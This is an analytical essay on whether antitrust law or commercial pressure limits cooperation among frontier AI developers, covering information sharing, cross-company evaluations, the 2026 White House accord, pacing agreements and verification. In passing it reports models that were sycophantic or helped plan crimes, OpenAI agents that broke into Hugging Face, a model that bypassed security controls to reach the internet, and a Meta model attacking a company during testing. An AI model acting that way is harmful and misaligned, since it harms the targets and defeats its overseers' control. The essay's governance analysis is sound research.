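Sharing warnings about dangerous abilities comes closest to the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. Forum members can send one another these warnings, but they have not announced any duty to stop work when they receive one.

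They have also agreed to limit how they use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards, all for safety or security. A company that learned about a rival's new capability could not use that knowledge to plan a competing product. Both an antitrust lawyer and a company worried about its secrets would ask for this sort of condition.

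The agreement came 20 months after the Forum was founded. For about a year, the Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement would cover and to set up legal protections. Antitrust law probably caused some of the delay, but the lawyers also had to protect intellectual property. The Forum also gives a practical reason for the agreement's narrow scope, which is that technical teams get information they can act on.

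About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures and is describing its own work. The companies have still set up regular sharing among most of the leading developers without an antitrust exemption, so the law has not prevented this kind of cooperation.

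SpaceXAI has not joined the Forum. The Forum's executive director listed the same six member companies when he testified to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). Antitrust law is a poor explanation for SpaceXAI's absence, because its rivals had already found a way to share information that satisfied their lawyers. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI declined or the other companies never invited it. The Forum says it wants to try sharing information with non-member developers.

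### Testing each other's public models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further than exchanging warnings. Each company looked for faults in a competitor's products and published what it found. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. In June and early July, Anthropic's researchers tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and ran the same tests on two of their own. Both companies switched off some of their external safety filters so the other's tests would work.

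The researchers used a version of Claude to invent difficult situations and hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with serious crimes, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

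Findings like these might put off some customers, but the companies limited that risk by testing only models that were already on sale. They also exchanged results before publishing on August 27 to avoid major misunderstandings. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, and it said in its half of the report that the new model was much less sycophantic (OpenAI, 2025).

In the exercise, Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, which some models write before they answer. Sharing this text with a rival's safety researchers would have been useful and probably lawful. It would not restrict anyone's output, and for a model already on sale it would reveal little about future plans. But it could help the rival train a better model, and when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the text from users.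 Bowman and colleagues do not explain why they lacked access, but commercial secrecy seems a more likely reason than antitrust law.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Nvidia mainly makes chips, but the others all build frontier models.

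*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor, and gives a board committee responsibility for the results. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

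The companies therefore give up little under the accord. Each can choose its auditor and release models on its own schedule, and Rugaber and colleagues note that some of the steps were already company practice. A breach would carry no legal penalty. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

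The companies later accepted common deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold their first board committee meetings by then. The deadlines are for setting up controls and don't stop anyone from training or releasing a model in the meantime.

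Government involvement does not make such meetings immune from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about and approved the program. The Supreme Court held that informal approval was no defense. Trump's signature would not protect executives who agreed on release dates at an accord meeting.

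Eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact. All four then publicly promised to meet regularly with one another about safety. They evidently did not think the lawsuit made such meetings too legally risky, at least when the White House hosted them.

Legal advice may still have shaped what they promised. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signers' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Lawyers would like that wording because it describes independent decisions, but executives who wanted to keep control of their own plans would like it just as much.

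### Working together against model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. All three could lose customers to cheaper copies, so they had a commercial reason to help one another.

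This work carries more legal risk than ordinary threat sharing because some of the suspects are competitors. If one developer warns the others about an account that seems to be copying its model, each can still decide alone what to do. But if they agree to shut out the same company, they start to look like established sellers boycotting a cheaper competitor. Omeed Assefi's remark that the Justice Department was monitoring the collaboration would have reminded their lawyers of that risk.

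The companies started anyway, without an exemption, which suggests that they will accept some legal risk when cooperation helps their business. Antitrust law may still have limited how much they cooperated. The Just Security article attributes a lack of cooperation against copying to antitrust uncertainty. That conflicts with Bloomberg's report, unless the sharing was so limited that it hardly counted as cooperation.

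Sharing information about how people copy AI models is one of the most plausible examples of cooperation limited by antitrust law, because the companies would profit from doing more of it. But a developer might also hold back because explaining how someone copied its model would show rivals where its defenses failed, and the details might include private information about customers. If Congress passes the Banks–Schiff bill and this sharing then increases rapidly, that would be good evidence that legal uncertainty had been the main obstacle.

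### Project Glasswing

Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing use a model called Claude Mythos to find and repair security flaws before attackers learn of them. In a ProMarket article on the project's antitrust risks, Madhavi Singh counts more than 40 members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. OpenAI and Meta were not among them.

Singh sees two main dangers. Members exchange technical data and best practices in private, which might lead them to act alike in the market. They also get a model their competitors cannot have. Google, for example, can use it to fix its browser while a smaller browser company waits. If the members jointly decided to keep others out, a court could treat the project as a group boycott, which may be illegal per se.

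The boycott argument depends on who chose the members. A company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers, so the risk is small if Anthropic drew up the list by itself. The risk would be much greater if Google or Microsoft had helped decide which of their competitors to leave out, but Singh offers no evidence of that. Most of the members use Anthropic's model to secure their own systems and do not compete with Anthropic in building frontier models. Glasswing therefore carries more antitrust risk than an exchange of malware signatures but much less than a pacing agreement.

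Members gave up little by taking part and gained something valuable. The larger sacrifice was keeping Mythos off the market, a decision Anthropic appears to have made alone. Amodei later said it had probably lost the company much of its lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The joint part of the project went ahead despite an arguable legal risk, as the commercial explanation predicts.

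Singh recommends that the members ask for a business review letter. The Justice Department can answer quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it cleared several joint efforts by medical suppliers to get protective equipment and medicine to hospitals faster. Anthropic has not announced that it asked for a letter before setting up Glasswing. Either its lawyers considered the risk small or the company thought the project was worth the risk.

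### Evaluators inside the companies

The pledges to admit independent evaluators are the best evidence for the antitrust explanation, because they are clearly lawful and could burden the companies. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei had in mind organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Evaluators would check that a developer followed its safety rules, assess how its models behaved and report incidents as they happened. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

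On September 12, Anthropic publicly pledged to accept evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman matched the pledge for OpenAI the same day. Such an evaluator could leak secrets or report something embarrassing just before an important launch. Both companies volunteered anyway, so commercial risk does not always stop cooperation.

There are reasons not to make too much of the pledges by OpenAI and Anthropic. Promising to admit an evaluator is easier than admitting one, and how much a company gives up depends on who chooses the evaluator and what it may publish. Both companies stood to gain, since OpenAI needed to restore trust after its agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic sells itself partly on caution. The pledges also involve little cooperation, because each company can admit an evaluator whatever the other does.

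Even so, the way the companies made their promises created a legal problem. Altman announced his pledge while agreeing that developers should pace frontier development, and the subscribers' complaint, as Stan describes it, draws on this kind of public statement. A careful lawyer might now tell a company to announce its evaluator without mentioning its rivals. The companies' promises would then look less coordinated, but each company could still keep its own.

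The accord extended a weaker form of embedded evaluation to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, whose outside auditors will assess internal controls but need not work inside the company. On November 30 Amodei suggested that Congress require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His proposal suggests that the other companies were not eager to follow Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily.

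### Incident reports and safety methods

A developer that discovers its model has deceived its testers could tell every rival what the model did, how staff noticed and what fixed the problem. The report would not need to mention prices or release dates, so it would resemble the threat data that the antitrust agencies approved for sharing in 2014.

Developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not appear to exchange full incident reports routinely. The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company formally notifies a government body about a serious event. It considers voluntary sharing better suited to near misses and early warning signs.

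The Forum also says that companies hold back information because they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability and competitive disadvantage, and because they are unsure what the law allows them to share. Antitrust could be part of that uncertainty, but the Forum does not single it out. It does warn that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to a regulator. An antitrust exemption would not remove that worry or stop a person harmed by a model from using an incident report in a lawsuit.

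Sometimes a developer cannot warn others about an incident simply because it does not yet know that it caused it. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, contained it and told law enforcement days before OpenAI realized that its own tests were responsible, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The Forum mentions the nuclear industry as a source of lessons. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of what went wrong at each one. Section 1 applied to those utilities too, but most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility that admitted a mistake did not lose customers to the others. This suggests that competition may discourage candor more than antitrust law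 does, although the utilities also faced pressure from a powerful regulator and a recent disaster.

Antitrust is an even weaker explanation for unpublished safety research. Bowman and colleagues write that a significant part of the work on testing models for misaligned behavior stays inside companies or comes out only after long delays, which can leave everyone with the same blind spots. A company that publishes a method on its own has made no agreement with a rival, so Section 1 does not prevent it from publishing.

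Some companies do publish, and Anthropic has released several of its tests for others to use. Researchers may also delay publication because they are busy or unsure of their results, and some safety work would help attackers if it became public. The Forum is trying to deal with that last problem by giving developers access to tools that are too sensitive for general release.

Private channels might also help with commercial worries. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of unshared safety research, suggested that companies' lawyers and press officers might let other developers see work they would not want the public to see. Antitrust could matter here, because a private exchange between rivals needs more legal care than a public paper. But the Frontier Model Forum's agreement already lets members use what they receive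 for safety research, so the lawyers have solved at least part of the problem.

### Limits on development

There is no public record of AI developers cooperating in ways that would slow development. Antitrust law is a serious possible explanation, but every other explanation fits too, because this kind of cooperation is also the most expensive and the hardest to check.

Shared stopping thresholds are the mildest of these forms of cooperation. Developers would agree in advance which results on which tests mean that work has to stop. The closest they have come was at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made promises to governments. Each said it would decide what level of risk was intolerable and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company kept the right to set its own threshold,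 contrary to AI Central's claim that developers have "coordinated capability thresholds" and are bound by mutual obligations. Setting thresholds separately keeps the legal risk low, but it also lets a company choose a threshold that its products are unlikely to reach.

The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on November 30, 2026, come closer to a shared threshold. Axios reports that developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. On the same day, Amodei called for a law, and Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) describes the Anthropic and OpenAI appeals as separate. The companies may have kept them separate on legal advice or because they disagree about what to do.

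Developers could lawfully take a smaller step by agreeing on how to measure a dangerous ability and leaving each company to decide how to respond. The Forum has started on this by using shared information to develop datasets for testing biological and cyber risks. If antitrust were the main obstacle to shared thresholds, this work should be moving quickly, because it carries much less legal risk than a promise to stop. The signers of the White House accord have left the choice of tests to later meetings, and how soon they make it would be a fair sign of how much they want common thresholds.

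No developers have announced a pacing agreement either. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for one. In the passages Nolan quotes, the signers blame a lack of "technical and governance tools" and do not mention antitrust, though "governance" could include legal permission. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told her that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. If he was right, antitrust law was not blocking an agreement in July, because many of the people whose support it needed were not yet asking for one.

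A very short joint delay would test the antitrust explanation better than a long pause. On November 30 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. If OpenAI and Google promised to do the same, each company would lose little ground to the others, but they would have an agreement about the pace of development, with the legal risk that brings. If antitrust law is what prevents cooperation, companies should avoid even this agreement. So far no one has reported one, which is modest evidence for the antitrust explanation. However, the wait may slow companies more if AI systems do more of the research, and a company might also doubt that its rivals were observing it.

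A limit on computing power would hold back every large model, including those that had passed every safety test, so a court could easily see it as a plain cut in output. It would also leave some companies with expensive chips they could not fully use. Either antitrust law or the commercial cost seems enough to explain why developers have not agreed on such a limit, so relaxing the law alone would probably change little.

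OpenAI has also never invoked its promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it. Doing so would raise obvious antitrust questions, but OpenAI can say that the condition has not been met, since the typical trigger in its charter is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. OpenAI could publish its own estimate of its rivals' chances without anyone else's consent, so it would not need an antitrust waiver, but it might have to admit that a competitor was ahead.

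## Commercial reasons not to slow down together

Even if Congress exempted pacing agreements from antitrust law, developers would still need to sell products and cover their costs. They would also have to worry about competitors that had not signed one, some of them in China, and about a president who does not want American companies to slow down.

### What a developer gives up by waiting

Anthropic's finances show the commercial pressure not to slow down most clearly, because the company had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Its annual revenue rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $81 billion by the end of October. That was up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

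Much of this money comes from new models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. After a six-month slowdown, the company would be selling models that most of its customers would normally have replaced by then. Some customers would keep paying for the older models, so the figure overstates how much revenue a delay would cost.

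A developer can also lose ground quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 145% in the second quarter of 2026 but only about 45% in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI had an impressive new one, though he says business may also be slower in summer.

Costs would not fall much during a slowdown. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, including more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. It has to pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceXAI, one of the rivals that would have to join a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*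 explains that Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash.

Anthropic is unlikely to run out of cash within six months, though. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share of the stock offering came to about $79 billion more. Shareholders cannot easily force it to go faster either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and commits the company to balancing profit against a public purpose. However, Anthropic might not win back the customers it lost during a slowdown.

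OpenAI has put off its own share offering until 2027. Clubic reports that Altman linked the delay to growing concerns about safety. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says instead that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. Either way, OpenAI now has another year to show investors that its models are at least as good as Anthropic's.

### Competitors that would not sign

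Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. He argued that each company already has good reason to be careful because it faces "significant liability" if its technology causes harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety, and Zuckerberg wrote that it did so without calling for everyone else to go first.

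Zuckerberg also expects trustworthiness to become one of the main ways customers choose between models (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). If so, a developer that takes extra time over safety may win sales. But these incentives did not prevent an accident at Meta in early August, when one of its models attacked a real company during a test (Punto Informatico, *Mark Zuckerberg*).

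None of Zuckerberg's reasons concerned antitrust law, so a waiver would not address them. He repeated his refusal in October, when Meta released two models that he said had reached the frontier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that an independent testing company ranked one of them first on cybersecurity tasks. Cyberattacks are one of the dangers that Amodei most wants time to prepare for, and a slowdown without Meta would have left that model on the market.

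A company that is far behind can stay out of a slowdown without making much difference, so Forlini overstates things a little in comparing a slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In September David Sacks could still describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. If that had remained true, the two could have slowed down without Meta, but Meta's October release made this much harder. Meta also plans to spend $145 billion on computing and other capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

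Competition from Chinese developers is another reason not to slow down. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones on average. By those estimates, a six-month slowdown could use up most or all of the lead.

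Customers can already switch to cheaper models. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. At Vercel, a service that lets software developers choose among models, open models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers continued to pay more for its models, but they might stop if those models no longer improved.

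Zuckerberg argued in August that delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is more secure than that, because it is easier to catch up with an existing model than to surpass it. Amodei would try to protect the lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. A US antitrust waiver would not help protect the lead, because it cannot make Chinese developers such as Moonshot slow down.

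### A government that wants speed

President Trump responded to the September proposals by writing that whoever masters AI wins, Clubic reports. He also pointed out that the government has considerable criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He could veto an antitrust exemption, and if Congress passed it anyway, he would still have ways to discourage a slowdown.

Anthropic had already learned that refusing the government can hurt a company's business. Early in 2026, it would not let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

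OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but it took the business. If the two companies had agreed to refuse it, they would have risked an antitrust case over a group boycott. But there is no sign that OpenAI wanted such an agreement, so the law probably did not change its decision. Anthropic also benefited from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart.

The government also has economic reasons to want AI companies to keep growing. Roughly 40% of the US stock market's value is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But Washington may become more sympathetic to a slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power there to shift and reports growing calls for restrictions on AI.

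### When a waiver would change the outcome

A simple game shows when antitrust relief would matter. Suppose there are only two developers, and each must either slow down or race. The scores below are invented. They include everything a company cares about, such as profit and safety, and higher is better.

| What the companies do | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 4 each |
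| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In Case A, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The scores include no legal penalty, so a waiver would not change either company's choice.

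In Case B, a company whose rival slows down gets 4 by slowing down too and only 3 by racing, so it has no reason to break a promise to slow down. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race too. Both companies could therefore end up slowing down or both could end up racing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A legal penalty can change what the companies choose in Case B. This example assumes they pay it only if both slow down, because customers would otherwise have little to sue over. If the expected penalty is 0.5 each, slowing down together is worth 3.5, still more than the 3 from racing alone. If it is 1.5, slowing down together is worth only 2.5, and each company would rather race. Any expected penalty above 1 prevents the agreement, and a waiver would make it possible again.

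Even a smaller penalty could matter, because neither company can be sure what the other will do. Without a penalty, a company in Case B should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With a penalty of 0.5, it has to be more than 80% sure. Talks could give the companies that confidence, which is a good reason for Amodei to want legal protection for conversations as well as for a final agreement.

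Cooperation may still be possible in Case A, because developers face this choice repeatedly. A company that breaks a slowdown gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, but if its rival never trusts it again, it gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. A company that cares enough about the future would therefore keep its promise. This incentive is weaker if a single burst of racing could put one company permanently ahead, which some developers think might happen with AI that improves itself.

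The companies in Case A could also sign a contract with a fine for racing. A fine of more than 1 would be enough to make a company slow down if its rival did. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so the companies would need legal permission much broader than a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Each company would still have to find out whether the other was cheating.

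### What companies did without an agreement

Decisions that a company makes alone show how developers behave when antitrust law is not in the way.

Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it narrowed that promise to delaying a model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it no longer promises to stop if a rival is close behind.

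Antitrust law cannot explain this change, because the original promise required nothing from other companies. Competition is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic also argued against pausing alone on safety grounds. The change fits both versions of the game, because in each one a company that expects its rivals to race does better by racing too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused later in the year. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet. Other developers also had accidents, and some had their own reasons to be careful, but none announced a pause to match OpenAI's. Meta released its new models in October.

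Anthropic's delays were more voluntary. It told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which may be the same one. He said no security incident had prompted it and it would last beyond January if safety work had not progressed enough. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay that day.

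METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would lose as much progress from its six-week delay as it would have lost from a three-month delay the year before.

The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit either version of the game very well, because a company that slows down alone gets 0 in both. A short pause can evidently benefit the company that makes it, since it might prevent a theft or another attack like the one on Hugging Face. That partly supports Zuckerberg's view. But most of the pauses dealt with a specific security problem, and no developer has announced a training pause of anything like six months. Companies might need an agreement to pause for that long, even if they don't need one to pause for a few weeks.

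### Which case fits the developers?

The developers' public support for slowing down is weak evidence of Case B, because a company in Case A would support it too. That company would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but would like it even better if only its rivals slowed down. A company's behavior after a rival slows down is much better evidence of which case it is in.

By that standard, Meta looks like a company in Case A. It released its October models shortly after OpenAI delayed training. Zuckerberg had rejected a joint slowdown in advance and had promised nobody that he would wait. He may also think the danger is smaller than Amodei does, which would lower the value of slowing down together in Meta's scores.

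There is more reason to think Anthropic might be in Case B. It warned investors that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company with this belief benefits from its rivals' caution as well as its own, and has less to gain from racing ahead and making an accident more likely.

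Investors did not seem to mind the November delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it. The shares may have risen for other reasons, or investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. But the increase makes it harder to argue that investors punish any company that slows down.

Other evidence points toward Case A. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's business plan is to have its models build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Having models build their successors is also the activity a pacing agreement would be most likely to restrict. Amodei has called a full pause "undesirable", partly because it would delay AI's benefits. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would not, antitrust law is not what prevents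 Anthropic from joining one, though he might still support a slower pace.

OpenAI's position has changed. In June it said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. By the time of the July employee statement, Altman was telling reporters that a slower pace was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. If OpenAI responds to Anthropic's November delay by also delaying, that will be better evidence of Case B than Altman's statements.

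The answer may also depend on how long the slowdown would last. Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly be in Case B for a delay of a few weeks, and a waiver might then help them. If the slowdown lasted six months and Meta and Chinese developers ignored it, the two companies would have much more to gain from racing.

### What six months might cost

Anthropic's disclosures allow a rough estimate of how much a six-month slowdown would cost one developer. If its annual revenue rate kept rising by $10 billion a month without a slowdown, as it did in October, the rate would go from $81 billion to $141 billion over six months. It would average $111 billion, so the company would take in half of that, or $55.5 billion, during those six months. The other rows show what happens if a slowdown reduces that growth.

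| Assumption | Change in annual rate each month | Sales over six months | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Up $10 billion | $55.5 billion | None |
| Joint slowdown, growth a little lower | Up $8 billion | $52.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Lone slowdown, growth halves | Up $5 billion | $48 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Lone slowdown, growth stops | No change | $40.5 billion | $15 billion |
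| Lone slowdown, customers leave | Down $5 billion | $33 billion | $22.5 billion |

The effects of slowing down alone can only be guessed at, and they could last well beyond six months. If growth stopped for those six months, Anthropic's annualized revenue would end up $60 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. If Anthropic then closed the gap steadily over a year, it would lose about another $30 billion in revenue. It would save some money on training and on serving fewer customers, but its fixed computing contracts would limit the savings.

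A loss of $15 billion is about 28 times the $540 million expected award in the earlier example of a written agreement to slow down, but this comparison misleadingly makes antitrust liability look minor. The $15 billion loss comes from slowing down alone, which carries no such liability. The legal risk comes only with a joint slowdown, which would cost the company much less.

The best reply to the claim that commercial pressure makes antitrust law irrelevant is that the pressure is weaker when companies slow down together. Customers leave a company that slows down alone because its rivals soon have something better, but most have less reason to switch if all the leading developers slow down. Roger Alford, the former Justice Department official, thinks the companies want an antitrust exemption for this reason. According to Clubic, he says they do not want to disarm alone while their rivals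 go ahead at full speed.

The legal risk is no longer small compared with the $3 billion cost of a joint slowdown. The $540 million example counted only people with $20-a-month subscriptions, but Anthropic also sells to thousands of businesses that could sue. If its customers together lost 5% of the value of what they bought and had a 30% chance of winning triple that loss, the expected award on Anthropic's sales alone would be about $2.4 billion. A waiver that also stopped private lawsuits could then remove almost half the total cost of joining the slowdown.

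The $3 billion figure assumes that nearly every serious competitor takes part. If Meta and Moonshot didn't slow down, Anthropic's losses would be closer to what it would lose by slowing down alone, and the waiver would matter less. Bringing in more competitors would lower the commercial cost but leave customers with fewer alternatives, which is the harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

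## Verification and distrust between rival developers

A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and if someone had first built the systems for checking. Anthropic also thought a meaningful pause would need developers in several countries, so an agreement among American companies alone would not have met its terms. In September Amodei asked for less, proposing that developers in democratic countries coordinate first.

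The conditions in June did not include antitrust relief. Anthropic said verification was the hard part, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that kept training in secret could take the lead. This is modest evidence that Anthropic was then more worried about cheating than about antitrust law, though it may not yet have consulted its antitrust lawyers.

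### What an inspector would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide an inspector's job into confirming that a developer's reported uses of computing are accurate and confirming that there are no unreported ones. For a pacing agreement, the inspector mainly has to account for training runs, research by AI agents, better algorithms and hidden chips.

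Large training runs are the easiest to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that companies plan pretraining months ahead and reserve hardware for it, which leaves records. But a company can stop pretraining and still improve its models. According to UA.News, when Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in November, he acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale internal research would continue and make up for some of the lost time. A rival that checked only for pretraining would have missed that research.

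Research by AI agents is harder to detect, because a chip running an agent that designs experiments does much the same work as a chip answering a customer. An inspector would have to know who was using the model and why. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how a company splits its computing between its own use of its models and its customers' use. A shift toward internal use would suggest that AI was doing more of the research.

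Such research can also be very cheap. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and did far better than two human researchers had done in about a week. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Still, an $18,000 project would go unnoticed in the accounts of a company that pays one supplier about $3.1 billion a month.

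Better algorithms let a company get more out of the chips it already has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually needs a bigger test, which is easier to spot. A cheating company could collect promising ideas during a pause and run the larger tests as soon as it ended.

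The other checks work only if a developer has no hidden chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. Suppliers' bills could help an auditor confirm how many chips a developer has, but one of Anthropic's suppliers is SpaceXAI, a rival.

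### From public claims to arms control

Researchers were working on this problem before anyone proposed a pacing agreement. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors looked for ways developers could make claims about their systems that outsiders could check. They recommended outside audits, shared records of incidents and a trial in which a developer would measure one project's computing in great detail. Their main concern was making companies' safety promises more believable in general, not a joint slowdown.

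Much of the later work, including the paper by Baker and colleagues, which Brundage co-wrote, is about agreements between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that well-resourced governments will try to defeat inspections. American companies are an easier case because they cannot use state secrecy laws to silence their employees and would have trouble hiding a large data center from their own government. Methods that are not yet good enough for a treaty might therefore be good enough for an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

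### What embedded evaluators can see

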